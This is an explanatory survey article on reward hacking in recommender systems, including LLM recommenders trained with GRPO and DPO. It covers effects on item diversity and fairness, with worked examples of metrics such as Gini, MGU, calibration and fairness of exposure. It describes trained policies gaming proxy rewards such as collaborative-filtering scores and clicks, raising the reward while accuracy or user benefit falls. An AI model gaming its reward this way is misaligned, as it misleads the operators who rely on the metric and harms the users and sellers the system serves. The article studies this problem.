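# Reward hacking in recommender systems trained on clicks and preferences: effects on diversity and fairness

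## How recommenders learn from clicks and preferences, and what reward hacking means

A recommender system picks the few items from a large catalogue that a particular person will see, such as the next videos in a feed, the products on a shop's front page or the posts at the top of a social network. Its model, called the recommender policy, takes in what the platform has recorded about the user (what they watched, bought, liked or skipped, and in what order) along with facts about the items, and produces a ranked list. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on large platforms, in which a quick retrieval model cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist, a slower ranking model scores the shortlisted items, and a re-ranking step may then adjust the list, for example to make it more varied.

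No one can write a formula for what makes a list good for the person reading it, so engineers train the policy to raise a measurable stand-in, called the proxy reward, such as the predicted chance of a click. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. In recommenders, a common shortcut is to show the same popular items to almost everyone, which can narrow the range of items people see and divide attention unfairly among the people who make and sell them.

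### What platforms record about people

Most of the data recommenders learn from is implicit feedback, which people generate by using a product, such as clicks, purchases and watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A platform that ranks this way treats engagement as a revealed preference, meaning a sign that the user wanted to see the post. A stated preference is what the user says they want when asked. The two can conflict, as when someone writes a long reply to an infuriating post but would say, if asked, that they would rather not see more like it.

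Implicit feedback is plentiful and costs nothing extra to collect, while survey answers are scarce. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows that the two can differ widely. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Measured against those answers, Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with slightly less than half of the matches the rules identified. Meta then trained a small additional model on the answers, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, so that a few thousand answers a day could inform the ranking for everyone. Precision rose to 63.2%, which still left more than a third of the supposed matches wrong.

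### One item, three ways of training

In an invented example, a small maker sells rosemary hair oil through an online shop. The shop's log shows that one shopper bought a wooden comb, then a shampoo bar, and then the oil. The oil competes for a place on her screen mainly with the shop's best-selling shampoo.

The simplest way to train a recommender is to predict clicks and rank by the prediction. Engineers fit a model to past displays of items, each labelled with what the user did, so that it outputs a probability for each kind of action. The platform then adds these probabilities up using weights it chooses, which are somebody's guess about what matters. Suppose the model gives an oil a 4% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a purchase, and gives a shampoo 6% and 0.5% for the same shopper. If a purchase counts ten times as much as a click, the oil scores 0.14 and the shampoo 0.11, so the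 oil ranks higher. If the two actions count equally, the shampoo scores 0.065 and the oil 0.05, so the shampoo ranks higher.

Large feeds still work this way, including the For You feed on the social network X. X released the feed's code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the feed ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement instead of hand-written features. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions.

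Research on the other ways of training now often starts from an LLM recommender, a large language model that outputs the next item for a user. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, put the user's history into the prompt as text and have the model generate an item's title. Without constraints, such a model will sometimes generate a product that doesn't exist, so software blocks every token (a word, word fragment or code) that couldn't lead to an item in the catalogue at each step. LLM recommenders are appealing partly because one model can replace separate retrieval and ranking stages, and because engineers can train it further with methods they already use on chatbots.

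Titles are long, so many systems give each item a short code. A semantic ID is a sequence of code tokens computed from the item's description, so that similar items tend to share codes. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compute semantic IDs from the title, categories, brand and description. Each ID has three levels with 256 possible codes at each, plus a fourth level that separates items with the same first three codes. The rosemary oil might become 17-203-88-0 and a lavender oil 17-203-41-0, so what the model learns about the first two codes applies to both. The alternative is an atomic ID, a single new token for each item, which shares no parts with other IDs.

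Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each recorded history, such as "comb, shampoo bar", the training procedure adjusts the model to make the title or code of the next item, here the oil, more probable as the continuation. Tan and colleagues consider it a weakness that SFT uses only the items people chose, because the model gets no explicit signal about which items should rank below them. Any later training starts from the fine-tuned model.

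Reinforcement learning adds a loop in which the policy proposes items, each proposal receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded proposals more likely. The simplest reward is a rule that gives 1 if the proposal is the item the shopper bought and 0 otherwise. Almost every proposal gets 0, so a reasonable wrong proposal counts the same as an absurd one. A reward model can score wrong proposals differently. In LLM recommenders, the reward model is often an older recommendation model that stays fixed while the policy trains. It supplies a collaborative-filtering (CF) score, learned from which users interacted with which items. The CF score can differ between a hairbrush and a car battery even though the shopper bought neither, but the policy is now trained on another model's estimate of her taste.

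GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the most common way to run this loop in the work discussed here. For one shopper the policy generates a group of candidates, and each candidate's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Candidates with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so, while a penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference model. Tan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use groups of 16. In a smaller example, the policy proposes four candidates, the shampoo, the oil, a brush and a soap, with CF scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2, so the shampoo gets an advantage of about +1.6 and the brush and the soap about −0.8 each. The oil, which she bought, gets exactly 0, so its advantage makes it neither more nor less probable.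 Under the exact-match rule, the oil would have received +1.7 and the other three −0.6 each.

The remaining training method uses preference pairs and no separate reward model. Each training example pairs a chosen item with a rejected one, here the oil and, say, a beard trimmer drawn at random from the catalogue. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures how much each item's probability has changed relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and widens the gap between the two changes in the oil's favour. This gap acts as an implicit reward, but it can grow even when the oil becomes less probable. If both items start at 1%, moving the oil to 2% and the trimmer to 0.5% gives a ratio of 4. Moving the oil to 0.8% and the trimmer to 0.2% also gives a ratio of 4, though the shopper is now less likely to see the oil than at the start. A random trimmer is easy to beat, so the model learns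 little from it. The choice of rejected items also affects how strongly DPO favours popular items.

### Measuring accuracy: HR@k and NDCG@k

To test a trained recommender offline, researchers usually hide the last item in each user's history and check whether the model can recover it. HR@k, the hit rate, is the share of test users whose hidden item appears in the top k recommendations. NDCG@k also depends on the item's rank. With one hidden item per user, a hit at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29. A miss scores 0, and the reported figure is the average over users.

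Li and colleagues test their recommender on 15,750 users and 7,819 items from Amazon's Beauty category. After SFT, it reaches an HR@10 of 0.0851, which means its top ten recommendations include the hidden item for roughly one user in twelve. Ten items drawn at random would include it for about one user in 780.

HR@k and NDCG@k only measure agreement with the log, because the hidden item comes from recorded behaviour. If people click on things they regret, a recommender can score well by predicting those clicks.

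### The definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

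Moving from A to B raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. When training produces such a change, it is reward hacking, even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to cheat.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. But a reward that leaves out only the kitchen is not hackable, because raising that reward never makes the owner worse off. So leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In general, though, once the set of policies includes every way of choosing actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

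A recommender that generates items according to probabilities has roughly that freedom, so nearly any click-based reward is hackable under this definition. An engineer therefore learns very little from knowing that a particular reward is hackable, and learns more by checking whether training actually goes from something like A to something like B.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to that question. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of an existing base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For an LLM recommender, the model after SFT is an obvious base policy, and in practice researchers measure the damage from reward training against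 it.

Requiring a correlation at the outset also captures what people usually mean by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how this typically happens. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes together with real quality. Harder optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where a high score no longer indicates quality. The survey also lists related terms that different authors use for much the same problem, including reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming.

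### Three outcomes that share the name

Work on recommenders applies "reward hacking" to at least three different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The least controversial example of reward hacking is a reward that rises while accuracy falls. Tan and colleagues trained an LLM recommender with GRPO on Amazon's Industrial and Scientific category, changing only the reward. HR@10 was 0.1705 with the exact-match rule and 0.0889 with CF scores from SASRec, a widely used model of user histories. NDCG@10 was two thirds lower with the CF scores. The CF reward kept rising during training while accuracy declined. SASRec reached an HR@10 of 0.1088 when it ranked the items directly, so the policy did worse than the model that scored it. That suggests the policy was earning high scores where the scores carried little information. Tan and colleagues saw a similar divergence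 between implicit reward and accuracy in a variant of DPO. If predicting the next item is the true objective, these results fit the formal definition of reward hacking.

Accuracy can also stay about the same while diversity falls. When Li and colleagues trained their Beauty recommender on CF scores, HR@10 went from 0.0851 to 0.0843, a difference that was not statistically significant in any of their three runs. But the number of different items ranked first across all users fell from 1,317 to 837. Li and colleagues use "hacked" in their title but call the result exposure collapse. Whether it counts as hacking is disputed, because diversity was never part of the reward.

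Research on image generators offers two explanations for why training on a reward reduces variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly treats the loss as reward hacking viewed in terms of diversity. It argues that every reward model has its own biases, and that training overfits to them until all the images share one style. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) explains how variety can be lost even without a flawed reward. Maximising expected reward concentrates a policy on a few outputs, even when many outputs earn similar rewards. The paper cites recent work that attributes this to a rich-get-richer effect, in which outputs that are already frequent receive more of the learning signal. On that view, repairing the reward model would not be enough to prevent the collapse, because it comes from the objective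 of maximising reward.

The recommender data partly support the first view. Li and colleagues also ran GRPO with a rule-based reward for accuracy and ranking. The number of different first-place items rose on Beauty, to 1,659 in the same set-up, and stayed within 13% of its starting value on a second dataset. Maximising a reward therefore doesn't always produce a collapse; something about CF scores contributes to it. The right term still depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted to display a varied catalogue but left that out of the reward, the result resembles the robot that neglects two rooms. If they cared only about the next purchase, they got roughly what they asked for, with a side effect. Even then, accuracy held only on average. Li and colleagues found that HR@10 fell by 9% to 56% for users whose hidden item was of middling popularity, depending on the dataset and the type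 of item code.

On a real platform, reward hacking means that a metric goes up while the user's benefit goes down. Accuracy on logged clicks can't detect this, because the problem is in the log itself, so researchers have to ask users. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users. They mixed the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed with the ten latest from accounts the person followed, and asked about each tweet whether the person wanted to see more like it. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. By this measure, engagement ranking served users worse on political tweets but not across the feed as a whole, and neither difference was large.

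Later studies tend to support the charge. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users on their personal values and compared their For You feeds with their feeds of followed accounts. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them, and people also engaged more with content they disagreed with. A post that clashes with someone's values may still do them good, so this is weaker evidence of harm than a direct complaint would be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the news feeds young adults curated for themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds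 did. If engagement were merely uninformative about their wishes, their feeds should have resembled the engagement-maximising feed about as much as the random ones did.

Asking people what they want doesn't guarantee a varied feed either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, which made the selection less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. In the study of young adults, the self-curated feeds kept a similar level of exposure to opposing views. The two results conflict, and the first comes from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person.

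### Diversity and fairness are different things

Diversity concerns how many different items people see and how evenly attention spreads over them. Fairness concerns who receives that attention and who receives good recommendations, judged by some standard of what they are due. The main results of Li and colleagues all concern broader exposure, which they note does not by itself establish fairness to users or item providers.

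A recommender can become more diverse and less fair, or the reverse. Suppose the shop with the rosemary oil has 100 visitors and shows each of them one product. At first it shows ten products ten times each, five from big brands and five from small makers, so small makers get half of the exposure. After retraining it shows 40 products, but big brands fill 90 of the 100 places. Diversity has quadrupled, while the small makers' share has dropped to a tenth. If the shop instead showed the oil to 50 visitors and the best-selling shampoo to the other 50, small makers as a group would get half of the exposure again, but only two products would be shown and all but one of the small makers would get no exposure. None of these counts measures whether visitors with unusual tastes get worse suggestions than everyone else, which is also a question of fairness.

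## How diversity and fairness of exposure are measured

Most measures of diversity and fairness start from exposure, which at its simplest is the number of users to whom a system shows an item. Suppose ten shoppers visit the shop with the rosemary oil, and each sees one recommended product from a catalogue of four. The recommender shows the shampoo to eight shoppers, the comb to one, the oil to one and the soap to none. After retraining, the counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2.

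### Diversity across users

Five measures in common use describe the change like this:

| Measure | How to compute it | Counts of 8, 1, 1, 0 | Counts of 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct top-1 items | Number of different items in first place across all test users | 3 | 4 |
| Catalogue coverage | Items shown at least once ÷ items in the catalogue | 0.75 | 1 |
| DivRatio | Different items recommended ÷ recommendations made | 0.3 | 0.4 |
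| ORRatio | Share of recommendations that go to the three most recommended items | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality of exposure, from 0 (equal) towards 1 (one item gets everything) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

For the Gini coefficient, sort the n items from least to most exposed, call their exposures e₁ to eₙ, and compute

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) · eᵢ ÷ (n · Σ eᵢ).

With exposures of 0, 1, 1 and 8, the four weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is 0 − 1 + 1 + 24 = 24 and the denominator is 4 × 10 = 40, so the result is 0.6. After retraining, the numerator is −6 − 2 + 3 + 9 = 4, so the result is 0.1.

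Real catalogues have Gini coefficients much closer to 1. The Beauty recommender that Li and colleagues trained, for example, had a coefficient of 0.916 over its top-ten lists before any reward training. If a system divides exposure equally among a fraction s of the items and gives the rest nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − s. An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 can therefore mean that half as many items are shown, which is easy to miss in a table of results.

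Li and colleagues mainly measure the number of distinct top-1 items, and say that exposure has collapsed if it falls at least 30% below its value after supervised fine-tuning. This threshold is a convention. The measure also covers only first place, and diversity in the rest of the list can change in the opposite direction. With their rule-based reward on Amazon's Sports category, distinct top-1 items fell from 840 to 788 while coverage of the top-ten lists rose from 0.269 to 0.304.

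*SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of LLM recommenders that output one item per user, uses DivRatio, the number of different items recommended divided by the total number of recommendations, and ORRatio, the share of recommendations that go to the three most recommended items. One of its fine-tuned models had a DivRatio of 0.142 on a dataset of books, or about 14 different titles per 100 recommendations. DivRatio depends heavily on how many users the test includes. With a catalogue of 500 items, it can't exceed 0.5 for 1,000 users or 0.05 for 10,000, so figures from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. ORRatio doesn't measure how recommendations are spread among items outside the top three. If those three take 80% of recommendations, it is 0.8 whether the remaining 20% go to one item or to two hundred.

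Coverage does not measure how often each item appears. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) evaluates recommenders on Jester, a dataset of 100 jokes and more than 60,000 users. With so few jokes and so many users, almost any system will show every joke to somebody. One standard recommender had a coverage of 1 on this dataset despite a Gini coefficient of 0.69.

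The Gini coefficient runs from 0 to 1, but a set of recommendations may not be able to reach either end. If four products share ten recommendations, the most even split is 3, 3, 2 and 2, which scores 0.1. Giving all ten to one product scores only 0.75. Rampisela and colleagues call this non-realisability, and rescale the measures so that the best and worst achievable results score 0 and 1. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2026) complains that many researchers propose fairness measures without working out which recommendations would get the best or worst score, or whether the formula ever divides by zero.

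None of the five measures depends on which items get the exposure. If the oil and the shampoo swapped places, so that eight shoppers saw the oil, every number in the table would stay the same. This is reasonable for a measure of diversity but strange for a measure of fairness, yet researchers use some of these numbers for both. According to *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023), a fairness measure called Qualification Fairness is the same quantity as coverage. A reported improvement in item fairness may therefore mean only that more items appeared at least once.

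### Diversity within one user's list

Intra-list diversity measures how different the items in a single user's list are from each other. It is the average distance over all pairs of items in a list of length k:

ILD = 2 ÷ (k(k − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over the pairs.

The distance d can be computed from the items' categories, their descriptions or a model's internal representation of them, and the choice affects the result. The simplest version sets d to 1 if two items belong to different categories and 0 otherwise. Researchers then average ILD over users.

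Intra-list diversity (ILD) can rise while diversity across users falls. Suppose a shop has eight products, two in each of four categories, and shows two products to each of four shoppers. If each shopper sees the two products from a single category, and each gets a different category, all eight products appear and coverage is 1, but every list has an ILD of 0, measured by category. If the shop instead shows everyone the same shampoo and the same comb, which are in different categories, ILD rises to 1 but coverage falls to 0.25, because six products are never shown. A study of exposure collapse therefore needs counts across users, which ILD can't replace.

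ILD also does not measure whether the user wants any of the items, so random lists from a large catalogue usually score well on it.

### Matching the user's history: MGU and calibration

A person who watches mostly thrillers may not want a list with equal numbers of every genre. Some measures therefore compare recommendations with what users chose before. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, divide items into groups, which can be genres or bands of popularity. For each group G they subtract its share of past interactions from its share of recommendations:

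GU(G) = share of recommendations − share of history.

Mean Group Unfairness (MGU) is the average of |GU(G)| over the groups. If users' history is 50% hair care, 30% skin care and 20% perfume, and the recommendations are 70%, 20% and 10%, the GU values are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and MGU is about 0.13. A score of 0 means the recommendations reproduce the proportions in the history.

MGU can't exceed 0.4 with five groups or 0.2 with ten, because the absolute differences can't add up to more than 2. The length of the list affects MGU too, and can reverse a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared SASRec with BIGRec, an LLM recommender, on a film dataset with five popularity groups. For the first recommendation, BIGRec looked far less fair, with an MGU of 0.104 against SASRec's 0.024. For the top 20, it looked fairer, with 0.013 against 0.028. The explanation they favour is that BIGRec's language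 model generates one title, and the system then ranks catalogue items by how close they are to it. Most of a top-20 list comes from this matching step, so the longer list is a poor test of the language model's own preferences.

MGU also pools all users before comparing, so opposite errors cancel. If one person watches only comedies and another only thrillers, a system could recommend thrillers to the first and comedies to the second and still have an MGU of 0.

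Calibration makes the comparison separately for each user. Write p(c) for the share of category c in the user's history and q(c) for its share in the user's recommendations. A common formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

C = Σ p(c) · ln(p(c) ÷ q̃(c)), where q̃ = 0.99q + 0.01p.

Mixing in a small amount of p keeps the formula from dividing by zero when a category is missing from the list. For someone whose history is 70% romance and 30% action, ten recommendations with seven romances and three action films give C = 0. Eight romances and two action films give about 0.03, while ten romances give 1.13, because the penalty is steepest when an interest is left out entirely.

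Neither calibration nor MGU over genres measures which items fill a category, so a system that shows every romance fan the same seven best-sellers can be perfectly calibrated. Both also use people's history as the target, even though people could only choose from what an earlier recommender showed them.

### Fairness of exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat exposure as something a ranking hands out to the people behind the items, such as job applicants, sellers or writers. Position matters here, since more people look at the top of a list than at the bottom. They take the attention at rank k from the discount in NDCG:

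v(k) = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + k).

The attention weight v is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third, and 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36 for the next three. If a system varies the order, an item's exposure is its expected attention, which is calculated by multiplying v at each rank by the item's probability of appearing there and adding the results.

Their example is a site that ranks six applicants, three men and three women, for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. Suppose the men's relevances are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women's are 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first, which gives them an average exposure of 0.71. The women's average exposure is 0.39, which is 45% lower, although the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03.

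What counts as fair here depends on the definition, and Singh and Joachims set out three:

- **Demographic parity** requires the two groups to have the same average exposure.
- **Equal treatment** requires average exposure in proportion to average relevance. The women should then get about 96% of the men's exposure (0.78 ÷ 0.81). To measure the violation, divide each group's exposure by its relevance and take the ratio. Here it is (0.71 ÷ 0.81) ÷ (0.39 ÷ 0.78), or about 1.75, where 1 would be fair.
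- **Equal impact** requires clicks in proportion to relevance, with the chance of a click modelled as exposure times relevance.

In this example, full demographic parity lowers the usefulness of the ranking to employers, measured by the discounted sum behind NDCG, by only 0.4%, from 3.819 to 3.803. But parity ignores relevance. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, parity would still require the same mixture of rankings, and roughly every second candidate employers saw would be unsuitable. Tying exposure to relevance avoids this, but requires trusting the relevance scores. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's small lead in relevance might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women.

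Fairness between groups can also leave large differences in exposure within them. In the original ranking, the third man gets half the exposure of the first, although his relevance is only 0.02 lower. Treating each person as a group of one would address this, but it would make the constraint much stricter.

The attention formula is an assumption about what people look at. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that stands out visually draws more attention than its rank predicts, so a list that is fair according to the formula may still distribute attention unfairly. Many studies of recommenders don't weight exposure by rank at all. Li and colleagues, for example, count an item once for every top-ten list it appears in, so their Gini coefficient doesn't change if an item drops from first place to tenth in every list.

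Researchers differ on how closely this kind of fairness is related to diversity. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* that the two are strongly connected and that diversifying recommendations is an effective way to make them fairer to items. Singh and Joachims call the motives fundamentally different, because diversified ranking aims only to serve the user, while fairness is owed to the items themselves. Both can be right. Spreading exposure will often help neglected sellers, but checking whether it did requires a measure that identifies those sellers.

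### Fairness to providers and fairness to users

Fairness to users usually concerns the quality of their recommendations. For two groups of users, Zhao and colleagues give the standard formula as the difference between the groups' average recommendation quality, measured by a metric such as NDCG. This gap can be 0 even when everyone gets terrible recommendations, so it means little without the averages. The same Gini formula can also measure inequality among individual users, with each person's recommendation quality in place of an item's exposure.

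Suppose four shoppers get one recommendation each. Three want a big brand's shampoo and one wants a small maker's oil. If the shop recommends what each shopper wants, the brand gets three times the oil maker's exposure. If the shop equalises exposure at two each, one of the shampoo buyers sees the oil instead. This closes the exposure gap between providers but opens a gap between users, because the hit rate drops from 1 to 2/3 for shampoo buyers and stays at 1 for the oil buyer. By the standard that exposure should follow demand, the first arrangement was already fair to both providers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than sixty papers in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* and found no consensus on what fairness is, so anyone who calls a recommender "fairer" needs to specify to whom and by which standard.

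### Why offline accuracy favours popular items

HR@k and NDCG@k are higher when a system recommends the item that a user chose next, and popular items are chosen more often. If the shampoo is the hidden item for 5% of test users, a system that recommends it to everyone has an HR@1 of 0.05 without using any information about individual users.

Even a model with good estimates, not just a lazy baseline, scores highest on accuracy by recommending only the product most likely to be bought. Suppose each of 1,000 shoppers has a 5% chance of buying the shampoo next and a 4% chance of buying the oil. Recommending the shampoo to all of them gives 50 expected hits, while recommending each product to half of them gives 45. The first policy therefore scores higher, but it gives the oil no exposure, even though about 40 of the shoppers will buy it. As with the job applicants, a difference of one percentage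 point determines the whole allocation.

Gao and colleagues trained SASRec on only 4,096 interactions, too few for it to learn much about individuals. On a dataset of CDs and vinyl records, its ORRatio was 1, which means that it put no more than three different albums first across about a thousand test users. Its NDCG@5 was still 0.0170, compared with 0.0140 for the best LLM recommender, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favored the model that showed everyone nearly the same albums.

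This preference comes from uncertainty about users. A system that knew each person's hidden items could recommend them, popular or not. Rampisela and colleagues built such lists from the hidden items, and on two of their six datasets they found recommendations close to the maximum on both accuracy and evenness for most pairs of measures. Real recommenders know far less about their users, so in practice the two goals often conflict. The log is also skewed toward items the system has already shown, because those are mostly what people click on.

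### Scoring accuracy and fairness together

Rampisela and colleagues tested five published measures that combine fairness and relevance into a single number. They used six datasets and four recommenders, each run without re-ranking and with three methods of re-ranking for fairness. On every dataset, the most accurate of these 16 systems was different from the one fairest to items. The five measures never all agreed on the best system, and in 73% of cases the system a measure ranked best was also the best on accuracy alone or on fairness alone.

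Averaging accuracy and fairness scores tends to favour whichever score varies more across systems. For example, three systems with accuracy and fairness scores of (0.94, 0.1), (0.93, 0.2) and (0.92, 0.3) have averages of 0.52, 0.565 and 0.61. This ranks them in the same order as fairness alone, because the fairness scores are spread ten times as widely.

Their alternative, Distance to Pareto Frontier (DPFR), first works out what is achievable on the dataset. An algorithm starts with the most accurate lists possible, built from the hidden items, then repeatedly replaces the most exposed item with a less exposed one and records both scores. This traces a Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where neither score can improve without worsening the other. DPFR is a system's distance from a chosen point on the frontier, by default the midpoint, and a smaller distance is better. The true frontier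 can be checked only for samples of two to five users, where the algorithm matched it exactly at least 93% of the time.

The simple average gave a different best system from DPFR in 29% of comparisons among the real systems, and in 74% among artificial ones whose accuracy ran from zero to the maximum. These differences count against averaging only if DPFR is the better measure, and the researchers who ran the test also invented DPFR. They also ran a more independent check of whether each score merely tracks the number of relevant items or the number of different items recommended. The average tracked these counts more closely than DPFR did on four datasets and less closely on two, a modest advantage for DPFR.

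Anyone using DPFR must also choose which point on the frontier to aim for, although on three of the datasets this choice made almost no difference, because the frontier was very short or the systems' accuracy hardly varied. The fairness scores behind DPFR are best when every item gets equal exposure, so a system can improve its DPFR by replacing a popular item that a user doesn't want with an obscure one that the user doesn't want either.

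## What clicks and watch time fail to record

Designers hope to learn what people want, but a recommender trained on clicks predicts only what they will click. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this mismatch as a serious and often hidden fault in algorithms that learn from behaviour. Better prediction doesn't fix it, because even a model that predicted every click correctly would not be predicting what people want.

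### Clickbait

People decide whether to click before they see the content, so a click mostly measures how appealing the title and thumbnail are. Suppose an exaggerated title gets 10 clicks per 100 displays and leaves 2 viewers satisfied, while an honest title on a similar video gets 6 clicks and leaves 5 satisfied. Ranking by clicks puts the video with the exaggerated title first, though it satisfies fewer than half as many people.

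In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention (people's continued use of the platform) rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

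That delay can lead platforms to the wrong conclusion about a change, because they typically test it for a week or two before launching it. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality measures, and the largest effects came from switching off the ones against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more posts displayed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

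### Watch time and the length of videos

Watch time accumulates only while someone is watching, so a misleading title can't raise it as easily as it raises clicks. But watch time depends heavily on the video's length. Someone who watches 28 seconds of a 30-second hair-care tip probably liked it, and someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after 90 seconds probably didn't, yet the second video gets about three times the watch time.

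Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, corrects for this by comparing each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) sets out the method. It sorts videos into length bands that widen exponentially, so that with a base of 2 one band runs from 16 to 32 seconds and another from 512 to 1,024. The score is then

q = earlier videos in the band that the user watched for no longer than this one ÷ all earlier videos in the band.

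If the user watched earlier short videos for 5, 8, 12 and 20 seconds, the hair-care tip scores 1. If she watched earlier long videos for 60, 120, 300 and 400 seconds, the abandoned video scores 0.25. In each training batch, videos with scores in the top quarter get a reward of +1, videos that users explicitly disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

Rewards from real user feedback avoid the errors of a learned reward model, and the one used at Kuaishou also removes most of the advantage of long videos. But a video that people watch to the end and regret still scores 1 unless they press "dislike". The reward can therefore still favor videos that people watch but don't value, so the claim by Kuaishou's engineers that rewards from real user feedback avoid reward hacking is too strong.

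### Items that nobody sees

People can't click on something they haven't seen, and they tend to read lists from the top. Suppose 1,000 shoppers visit the shop with the rosemary oil. The shampoo is in first place, where everyone sees it, and 40 people click. The oil is in tenth place, where only 100 people see it, and 5 click. So 5% of the people who saw the oil clicked on it, compared with 4% for the shampoo. But if the log counts all 1,000 page loads as displays of the oil, its click rate appears to be only 0.5%.

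The usual correction divides an item's clicks by the estimated number of people who saw it. This works if the estimate is good, but the result is noisy for items with few viewers. If two of the five people who clicked on the oil had not, its corrected rate would have been 3%, below the shampoo's. For a soap that the shop never displays, the correction gives zero divided by zero. The shop would have to display the soap to someone to find out whether people want it.

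### Acting on impulse

People also do things on these platforms that they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have wanted more, or she may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the wishes of the reflective side as what the user really wants. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. They call p the content's moreishness. With probability q, the reflective side still wants more after an item. While that interest lasts, each item brings an average value v, and each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could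 have been doing. Once the interest ends, impulse may keep her there for a while, paying W and gaining nothing. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both are 0. With v = 1.4 and W = 1, the formulas give the following:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
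| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

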